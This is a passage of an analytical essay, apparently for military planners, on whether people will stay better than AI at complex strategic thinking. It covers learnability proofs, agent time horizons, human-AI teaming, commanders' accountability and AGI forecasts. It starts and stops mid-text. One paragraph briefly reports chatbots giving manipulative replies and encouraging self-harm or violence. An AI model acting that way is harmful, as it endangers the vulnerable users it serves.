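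Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations, each paired with what a person did. From these she has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behaviour at least somewhat more often than chance would. They compare this with a puzzle that computer scientists regard as intractable. The solver receives pairs of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, knows that either some short program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and has to say which is true. If the engineer had a fast method for her problem, she could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on these pairs and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing. Since the puzzle is regarded as intractable, she can't have such a method.

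The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in this proof, described in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The engineer needs to learn only from human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The puzzle can use pairs with almost any pattern, including one as scrambled as a secret code, so a method could work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle.

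Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines already do. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so learning to recognise images, or to tell bright pictures from dark ones, should be intractable too. In his view, van Rooij and her colleagues have proved only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which theorists have known since 1984.

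To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour itself is too hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. The right bias can make an otherwise hopeless search easy, as it did when engineers designed networks to suit natural images. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved that machines can learn human-like thinking.

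In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that physical processes have already produced creatures with human language. If no tractable process could do that, our existence would be an extremely unlikely accident, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This is a good reason to doubt an absolute barrier, but evolution took billions of years, and a process that is tractable in theory can still take too long to matter by 2040.

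For a planner, the proof's more important weakness is that it concerns copying human thought. Deep Blue won at chess without thinking as people do, and a machine strategist might do the same. So even a valid proof that machines can't become human-like would not show that people will keep outperforming them.

### Abilities that machines may lack

Guerzhoy finds that many objections to language models come down to the claim that a machine could have the ability in question but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest this is because AI systems learn mostly from what people have written and done, which leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A scientist who drops three bad ideas before finding a good one usually publishes only the good one.

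Mineault and his colleagues call the missing part cognitive dark matter and name six abilities that rely on it: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (inferring a new explanation from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. Margondai and colleagues list similar lasting human advantages and add staying reliable through long tasks and acting in the physical world. Both lists rest partly on old results, so each item needs checking against newer ones.

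Humans might keep an advantage in noticing their own errors. Mineault and his colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions were most often invalid. In the case the researchers illustrate, the program had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. When they gave one coding agent repeated feedback, it kept trying the approach that had failed. The researchers expect newer models to fix this particular fault, but they present it as an example of a wider weakness.

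Margondai and colleagues cite older evidence, a 2024 study in which language models mostly said they were 80 to 100% confident, whether or not they were right. Part of the cause may be easy to change, since developers usually score models in ways that reward a confident guess over admitting ignorance. The superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for AI winning Olympiad gold suggests that people are not well calibrated either. A change in training could remove the human advantage in calibration without any scientific breakthrough.

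**Learning from few examples.** Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Margondai and colleagues report that language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many, and that systems limited to a child's supply of words rarely match them. This gap is well documented, but it doesn't always give people an advantage at work. A developer pays for training once and can then run thousands of copies, and where records are plentiful, it hardly matters that a person would have needed fewer. People benefit most where there are few cases to learn from, such as crises between nuclear powers. A new learning method that needed far less data could seriously weaken this advantage.

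**Learning on the job.** A new officer is more useful after a year on the staff because she remembers what went wrong and adjusts. Most AI models stop learning when their training ends, although they can use notes and whatever fits in their working context. Further training on new material can make a model lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In March 2026, *The Novelty Bottleneck* reported that no current system learned during a task in the way people do.

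*The Novelty Bottleneck* also argues that while agents can't learn mid-task, the human effort needed to guide a project grows in proportion to its size, because new decisions keep coming up. If agents learned as they went, the effort of giving instructions might grow only with the logarithm of the size. Going from a 100-hour project to a 1,000-hour one would then add no more effort than going from 10 hours to 100. The paper expects such learning to require a new kind of system, not just a larger one. It also cites Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company and regards models' weak ability to generalise as a solvable research problem. Learning on the job has the best claim of any ability on these lists to be a current human advantage, but it is also highly vulnerable to a surprise advance, since one successful method could spread to many systems within months.

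**People may stay better at handling real novelty.** Margondai and colleagues cite GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but require several steps and tools. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 15%. AI systems have since improved substantially on GAIA and closed most of the gap with people on another test, ARC-AGI-2. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in small interactive worlds without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them, but the best AI scored under 1% when the test came out in March.

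By September, the ARC Prize Foundation had reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Small, self-contained puzzles with unfamiliar rules are therefore no longer a safe example of human superiority. Real research is more open-ended, and the two rejected results in the test by Kirgis and colleagues are weak evidence that people are still better at choosing which ideas are worth pursuing.

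**Understanding other people.** Mineault and his colleagues point to chatbots that gave tone-deaf or manipulative replies, and in the worst cases encouraged self-harm or violence. These failures don't show that people are better at every social task. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is only part of understanding people, but anyone who claims that humans are generally better at dealing with people now has to specify which skills they mean.

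Mineault and his colleagues argue that these gaps exist because AI progresses quickly where there is plenty of data and a clear test, and slowly where there isn't. They surveyed 37 benchmarks that leading companies had used for models in late 2025 and found that hardly any tested the abilities on their list. ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility, was one of two clear exceptions, and models could solve most of it within months. If they are right, a human advantage may last mainly because nobody has measured it well, and building a good test for it may help to end it.

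They want to speed this up by recording people's eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity during difficult tasks, and training AI on the results. About 500 hours of good recordings would be enough for a first trial. Nobody knows yet whether this would work. They also accept that ordinary AI research might close the gaps before neuroscience has much effect.

### Half the time is not most of the time

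Evidence that people outperform AI on long projects has dated quickly. In a comparison of machine-learning research tasks cited by Margondai and colleagues, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Agents in a simulated software company completed about 30% of their tasks, and every model tested in a simulated vending-machine business had some runs that failed and never recovered. These results date from 2024 and 2025. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has reached a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it is estimated to succeed at half of tasks that take people that long. Few employers would accept that success rate from staff.

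The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the work would take a person. This gives a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task has to be for the agent to succeed more often. It is the 50-step calculation with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, so the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

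If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 0.5^(*t*/*T*). For an 80% chance, *t* has to be about 0.32 × *T*. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% chance of completing only tasks of about five hours or less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) found a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord later withdrew his hypothesis. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a new analysis in which an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. This implies that an agent with a given 50% horizon is better at very long tasks than his first model predicted, but worse at short ones.

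Mineault and colleagues fitted such a curve to METR's data. It replaces *t*/*T* in Ord's formula with (*t*/*T*)^*k*. The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls during the task when *k* is smaller. For leading models since GPT-4, *k* averages about 0.68. The table applies both versions to a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if the failure rate falls (*k* = 0.68) |
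|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

The bottom row is very uncertain, because METR's tests have too few tasks to measure such high success rates. Another curve that fits the data about as well gives a 99% horizon roughly twenty times longer.

It is also unclear whether agents really become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that the same pattern can arise because some tasks suit an agent better than others. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. If an evaluator mixes the tasks together, the failure rate appears to fall from 28% in the first hour to about 8% an hour between the fourth and eighth, because nearly all the successes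 on longer tasks are on the kind that suits the agent. Evaluators can tell the two explanations apart by running the same tasks many times. If the mixture explains the pattern, an army could learn which tasks suit the machine and use it reliably for those alone.

Mineault and his colleagues see a lasting human advantage in the shape of these curves. People's success rates fall much more slowly as tasks get longer, with a *k* of about 0.36, perhaps because people notice mistakes and change course. But this slower decline doesn't put people ahead at the task lengths METR has measured. They succeeded at half of the tasks lasting about 90 minutes and only about 20% of those lasting 16 hours, where Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time. If both curves continued unchanged, people would overtake the model only on tasks of about 230 hours, at which both would succeed less than 2% of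 the time. That is far beyond the data, and people taking a test may give up sooner than they would on their own projects.

The reliability gap also looks more like a delay than a barrier. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled about every 204 days and the 50% horizon about every 207. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, it will reach any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does. In the right-hand column of the table, the 99% horizon would take about three years to grow from two minutes to 16 hours. Unless the trend breaks, planners can therefore count on machines being unreliable for only a few years. A technique that let agents catch and repair their own errors could shorten that period.

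### People beside a better machine

People might not need to outperform machines if they could improve the machines' results by working with them. Chess once seemed to support this idea. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. But as Dear pointed out, computers alone can now beat such teams.

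The better a machine becomes, the more accurate its human supervisor has to be to add anything. Suppose a machine gets 90 answers in 100 right and the supervisor corrects half of its ten errors, which gains five answers. If the supervisor also wrongly overrules one in ten of the correct answers, the team loses nine and its score falls to 86. To break even, the supervisor can wrongly overrule no more than one correct answer in 18. If the machine gets 98 right and the supervisor still corrects half of its errors, the limit is one in 98.

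Experiments mostly fit this pattern. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, measuring effects in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared.

| Comparison | Average effect of the human-AI team |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
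| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In these experiments, people usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI alone outperformed people alone, adding a person usually made the results worse. Most of the experiments used simple classification systems from before today's language models, and the findings varied widely. The averages describe that research better than they predict how a commander would work with a system from 2026.

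A trial with GPT-4 also supports this. Doctors who could use it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

People can trust AI too little or too much. In one study, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and treated them as if they were independent of the evidence the radiologists had already seen. In another, radiologists' accuracy in reading breast scans fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Experienced radiologists lost less accuracy, but they were still misled. Telling people to trust AI more would therefore reduce the first kind of error but worsen the second.

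Better design can help weaker judges assess AI answers. In some experiments, two AI systems argued for opposing answers using information the judge lacked, which raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 88%. The gain shrank or disappeared when the debaters had no extra information. Human-AI teams have also outperformed both people and AI working alone in some controlled tests.

The argument for human-machine teams is strongest where the person has information the machine lacks. A local commander may know that a unit is exhausted even though it has reported that it is ready. Better reasoning alone would not give the machine that fact, but sensors, recorded conversations or a frank message from the unit might. Collecting more data could therefore remove this human advantage without any advance in AI.

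### Commanders and the limits of prediction

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022), who studies strategy at the University of Aberdeen, makes one of the fullest arguments for keeping human commanders. He argues that AI can speed up the OODA loop, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, but cannot supply the understanding needed to orient. John Boyd, the American military theorist who devised the loop, thought orientation mattered most. It covers the experience, culture and expectations that determine what a person notices and how they interpret it.

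Evidence could show part of his argument to be wrong. He says that AI's predictions get worse when data are scarce, biased or deliberately falsified, as a commander should expect in war. No country has records of a nuclear exchange, so an AI system would have to learn about one from simulations. Opponents in war also change the rules, while game-playing programs have succeeded where the rules are fixed. He argues that people cope with new situations by finding the best available explanation and reflecting on their own thinking.

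Like AI systems, human commanders have never fought a nuclear exchange and have to learn from exercises and history. Johnson accepts that their intuition produces biases and blind spots. Scarce data therefore give people an advantage only to the extent that they learn more than AI does from a few cases. His article, which appeared four months before ChatGPT, describes algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated". He limits his argument to narrow AI, built for particular tasks, and concedes that AGI could in principle complete the whole loop alone and outwit any human opponent. A surprise advance of that kind would defeat the empirical part of his argument.

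In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Layton (2025) writes that AI arguably cannot understand human will, and so cannot work out how to make an enemy lose heart. He expects armies that rely on AI to prefer wars of attrition, in which they can count the losses. He suggests this may have contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, but says nobody could prove it. A sufficiently good predictor could refute this claim about AI too, because a machine doesn't need to have a will to predict when an opponent will give up.

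The other part of Johnson's argument is normative. He asks which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, when a state should seek peace and when restraint is better than force. A machine might predict the deaths and territorial losses from each option more accurately than any general. But it couldn't learn from any number of battle records how much territory is worth a thousand lives. Someone has to decide that, and predicting accurately doesn't give a machine the right to decide for the people who will bear the consequences.

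Johnson often doesn't separate what machines can do from what people should decide. He says that strategic thinking needs empathy, compassion and mercy, and that algorithms cannot encode them. A test could prove him wrong if he means that a machine without these qualities will make worse predictions or plans, but not if he means that such choices belong to people.

### Keeping decisions whoever is better at them

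Margondai and colleagues similarly distinguish two meanings of judgement: knowing what to want and being able to check the result. A better machine could take over the checking. People wouldn't necessarily lose their role in choosing the aims, although the machine's advice may influence what they choose.

Accountability gives people another role because, as the chaplain Timothy Mallard argued, nobody can put a machine on trial. A more capable machine would not weaken this argument, but a change in the law might. For example, a legislature could let operators meet their responsibilities through insurance and compensation instead of naming a decision maker.

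Humans might also keep an advantage in legitimacy, because a decision can be accurate and still lack authority. Even if a machine could predict exactly how a country would vote, the election would still be necessary, since citizens accept losing partly because they had a say. People may likewise accept a verdict partly because a judge heard their case, or a war partly because an elected government decided on it. This advantage could end through a political surprise, if enough people came to accept a machine's authority.

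The law can require human control without ensuring that people exercise it. Margondai and colleagues report that in 2022 Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require. Such policies can make a faulty system seem safe. Layton describes how Israeli personnel approved targets in Gaza that a system called Lavender had selected, often after considering them for about 20 seconds. A person made each final decision but had little time to judge whether it was right.

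A human role may therefore survive a breakthrough even if the judgement that justified it disappears. If a commander is there to take responsibility, he needs enough time and information to refuse. That slows the force, and this disadvantage grows as machines get faster and better. An opponent who accepts no such delay could pressure an army to drop the requirement, even if the reasons for it were still sound.

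Some people prefer other people to machines. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades, yet spectators still follow the human world championship because they care who wins. Pupils may work harder for a teacher they don't want to disappoint, and some patients want to hear bad news from a human doctor. These preferences can protect jobs for a long time where the human relationship is part of the service. They protect jobs much less where people mainly want a result. For example, a patient who prefers a human surgeon may change her mind if a machine's patients are twice as likely to survive.

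## How confident can a forecast of human superiority be?

Advances that nobody can yet describe could end many of the advantages people still have over machines. A planner can't list such advances and give each a probability, but she can partly account for all of them together by estimating how far to trust the reasoning behind a forecast.

### Making room for an unknown surprise

Suppose a forecaster extends the recent trend in AI and concludes that people have a 90% chance of still being better than machines at military strategy in 2035. The other 10% covers surprises that her method allows for, such as somewhat faster growth along the same curve. It doesn't cover model uncertainty, which is the chance that the method itself is wrong, perhaps because a new way of training makes the old trend irrelevant.

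Now suppose a planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the trend is the right guide. He doesn't know what would replace it, but guesses that across the alternatives people would have a 40% chance of staying ahead. His overall estimate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% + 8% = 80%

The chance that machines overturn the forecast has doubled from 10% to 20%, and the forecaster did not have to specify what the breakthrough would be. The table gives the overall chance of human superiority for other guesses, with the trend forecast held at 90%.

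| Trust in the trend | Alternatives average 20% | Alternatives average 40% | Alternatives average 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| 80% | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% |

Trust in the method limits how confident the planner can be. If he trusts the trend at 80%, his estimate can't exceed 92%, even if he thinks people are certain to stay ahead under every alternative.

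Model uncertainty can sometimes raise the overall chance of human superiority, because the alternatives may average more than 90% if most of them involve AI stalling. The calculation also applies to an army that wants to replace its staff officers with AI. If its trend forecast gives a 90% chance that AI will be good enough by 2035, the same guesses lower that to 80%, which doubles the risk that AI won't be good enough.

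Some forecasters have already allowed for their own doubts, so a planner who adjusts their figures again would count the same uncertainty twice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, avoid this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by publishing their model's output and their own adjustments separately. Their model predicts when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep using for coding than keep its human software engineers. The model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought those figures were too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He would have reached the same figures by giving the model 80% of the weight and the remaining 20% to alternatives that put the chance at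 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify. He was pleased with an earlier adjustment of this kind, which had moved a model's date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030.

Three months later, they were surprised in the opposite direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, the model's original date was closer than Lifland's adjusted one, but still too late. Forecasters who allow for unknown mistakes should therefore widen their range of dates in both directions,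 and they need a separate reason to move the central date.

Agreement between methods can also make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. In August the group used three methods to predict when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The dates were similar, which made Daniel Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But all three methods extend recent trends in the same industry, so a break in those trends could make them all wrong. The same few people also chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

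### Turning a long forecast into a yearly risk

Frazier and colleagues call it "highly likely" that commanders will remain the sole decision makers in 2040, but many readers will think the team is more confident than it is. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* reports that people typically take the phrase to mean 80 to 95%. Those readers will plan for a 5 to 20% chance that commanders lose that role, while the team allowed for 15 to 29%.

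If a forecast has a risk *h* of failing each year, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. The team's 15 to 29% risk over sixteen years is equivalent to about 1 to 2% a year.

The history of such forecasts gives a rough check. Dreyfus's claim about chess lasted 32 years, Hofstadter's lasted 18, Hut's claim about Go lasted 19, and Levy and Murnane's claim about driving lasted 16, if Waymo's public taxi service counts as refuting it. Four failures in 85 years is a rate of 4.7% a year. But people remember these claims because they failed. Doubts about two predictions have held up, Simon's in 1965 that machines would do all human work and Hinton's that they would replace radiologists. Adding their 61 and 10 years lowers the rate to 2.6%. A fair sample would include many more forgotten claims that never failed, so 1 to 2% a year is not obviously too low for the past.

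An estimate that assumes a constant yearly risk may be too low for the future. A constant risk suits events like lightning strikes, which don't become more likely over time. Machines keep improving, so the risk should usually be higher in 2039 than in 2026. For example, if the yearly risk doubles every four years and totals 20% over sixteen years, it starts at about 0.4% and ends at about 3%.

The risk may also depend on how much AI progresses rather than on how many years pass. At a constant 1 to 2% a year, the total risk over the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040 is 13 to 26%. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR thinks it probably is at Anthropic, that period will contain twenty-eight years of progress at the old rate, and the total risk rises to 25 to 45%. METR's estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but it shows how a risk estimate that was reasonable in 2024 could become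 too low within two years.

### What are forecasters predicting?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

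Expert forecasts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. The often-quoted date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. These figures multiply the forecast probabilities by 80% to account for the one in five chance that it doesn't. They are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

| Period | Chance of AGI by the end of it | Yearly risk during it |
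|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

The panel's estimate of the risk up to 2039 is within the range that the War College team's wording implies, but the two forecasts are about different things. The institute defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine could become the better strategist long before it met this standard, because it might still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. It could also meet the standard and remain the worse strategist, either because it fails at the 10% of a strategist's tasks that matter most in a crisis or because the best commanders can still beat it.

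Definitions make an even bigger difference in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Assuming that science continues without disruption, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but the 50% date for full automation of every occupation was 2116. Both definitions require machines to work better and more cheaply than people. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that are better at every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. An AI Impacts researcher has replied that people can reasonably dispute whether an occupation is only its tasks. Some respondents may have thought of responsibility or trust. But the 69-year gap also suggests that many people's answers depend on the wording of the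 question.

The forecast dates have also moved quickly. The date by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

The AI Futures Project uses milestones tied to AI companies. One is a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The milestone closest to the end of human superiority in complex thinking is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

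| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100, about 20% by 2039 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
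| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down much, the AI Futures Project's members give roughly even odds that machines will surpass the best experts within about a year, while the institute's panel gave about a one-in-five chance that machines would meet a less demanding standard within thirteen years. The panel answered half a year before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so the two forecasts also draw on different evidence. After reading the same assessment, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

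Crowd forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In the Metaculus forecasts that Dear used, the dates for a weak form of AGI and for a system better than people at every cognitive task were about two years apart.

A planner who consults a single expert will miss much of the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about her doubts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the institute's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

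### How has the expert panel done so far?

Only a few of the panel's forecasts have come due, but the panel seems to have been too cautious about what AI can do on tests. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, by METR's measure, the longest task any AI system could complete with 80% reliability would take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of its panel's predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

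The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take less than half a year at one doubling every four months, or about nine months at the slower rate METR measured in 2025, one doubling every 204 days. The experts must therefore have expected the trend to slow sharply, or doubted that it would carry over to longer tasks.

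Mathematics may provide another early result. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year at an even rate. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems. If the proof stands, it came fourteen years before the deadline. An early proof doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the even rate implies less than a one in ten chance of success so soon.

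Between 2025 and 2026, the panel raised its estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. The institute asked for ratings on a ten-point scale on which electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that one of the panel's questions assumed too much progress. The question offered three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose a future in which AI had stagnated. The critic feared an anchoring effect, in which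 people raise their own estimates after seeing an ambitious scenario labelled "slow".

A member of the institute's team replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that best matched their views, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The team member also said that other questions covered more of the range, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic answered that careful readers can still be anchored, and that only a second version of the question could show how much the wording mattered.

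By late 2026, the programming part of the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. The household robots still look some way off. Whichever parts come true, the question was badly suited to measuring the chance that AI stalls, which is one of the things planners most need to know.

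The critic and a blogger called titotal also found a mistake in how the institute presented the answers. It had asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. These are different quantities. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The institute corrected its wording.

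### The chance that people stay ahead for longer

The panel's figures also imply a good chance that people will keep an advantage for a long time. They put the chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065, when children who start school in 2026 will be 45, at 40%. Asked how important AI will be in 2040, experts on average gave a 30% chance that it will be less important than electricity.

AI progress may slow for lack of money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that growing investment multiplies AI's computing power by about 2.5 each year. Five more years at that rate would raise investment nearly a hundredfold, which few investors could pay for. If investment stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving, AI's effective computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the old pace, so progress that would have taken fourteen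 years at the old pace would take until about 2049. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test them.

Data could run short too. Lifland thinks that including data as a factor in the group's model would probably lengthen its timelines a little, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic (AI-generated) data. Electricity and local opposition to data centres are also limits.

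Some researchers expect progress to slow for deeper reasons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however large developers make them. Ord has argued that many recent gains came from spending more computing power on each answer, which makes each use of a model more expensive. If either is right, the trend since 2024 is a poor guide to progress in the 2030s.

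Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the fast forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and that the real tasks AI can reliably complete are much shorter. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart would predict. This slower growth is relevant to complex thinking because problems such as a naval blockade resemble messy work much more than they resemble tests.

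Naam's data leave out Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures, and METR's evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. METR's estimate is also based on a benchmark index, while Naam measures work. So models could be improving twice as fast on tests while their usefulness on ill-defined problems grows much more slowly. Four months is a short period for judging a trend.

People could also choose to slow AI down. Lifland and his colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks that companies or governments might limit the rate of progress. If that happened, an army that had replaced its officers because of a forecast for 2030 could find that the machines it expected were illegal or years late.

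### Do invented probabilities carry any information?

A sceptic could object that the planner at the start of this section made up both the 80% and the 40%. Nobody can count how often unknown breakthroughs happen, so the calculation may only make a guess look like a measurement.

Good evidence supports this objection. The forum post about the expert panel cites an earlier survey by the same institute, in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds after seeing examples such as the risk of a lightning strike. Changing the form of the question changed the answer 750,000-fold, so the researchers could learn very little about what people believed from at least one version.

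But forecasts don't always go wrong like this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, so the results support numerical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores more than forecasts of whether humans will still be better at crisis strategy in 2040.

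The planner can base his trust in a trend on how often similar methods have failed. In the contest that Steinhardt's group set up in 2021, two of the first four results fell outside ranges that should have missed only one result in ten. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to an event that happened within three months. These cases are few, and some were well known because they were surprising, but they make 80% trust seem too high for a forecast that runs to 2035.

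A planner who refuses to estimate the chance that machines will outperform an army's commanders still has to assume some chance when making the plan. If the army makes no provision for such machines, its budget and training will be the same as if the chance were zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against giving a claim zero probability, because no evidence can then raise it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a planner gives a 1% chance that the trend is about to break, then sees a result that is twenty times as likely if it is breaking. His estimate rises to about 17%. If he had started at zero, his estimate would stay there, because multiplying zero odds by any number gives zero.

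A planner can also try several guesses to see whether the choice between them matters. Suppose three planners each weight and combine three views about whether AGI will arrive by 2039. The expert panel's figures imply a 20% chance. The other two figures, 90% for the fast view and 5% for the view that AI will stall, are invented for this example, as are the weights.

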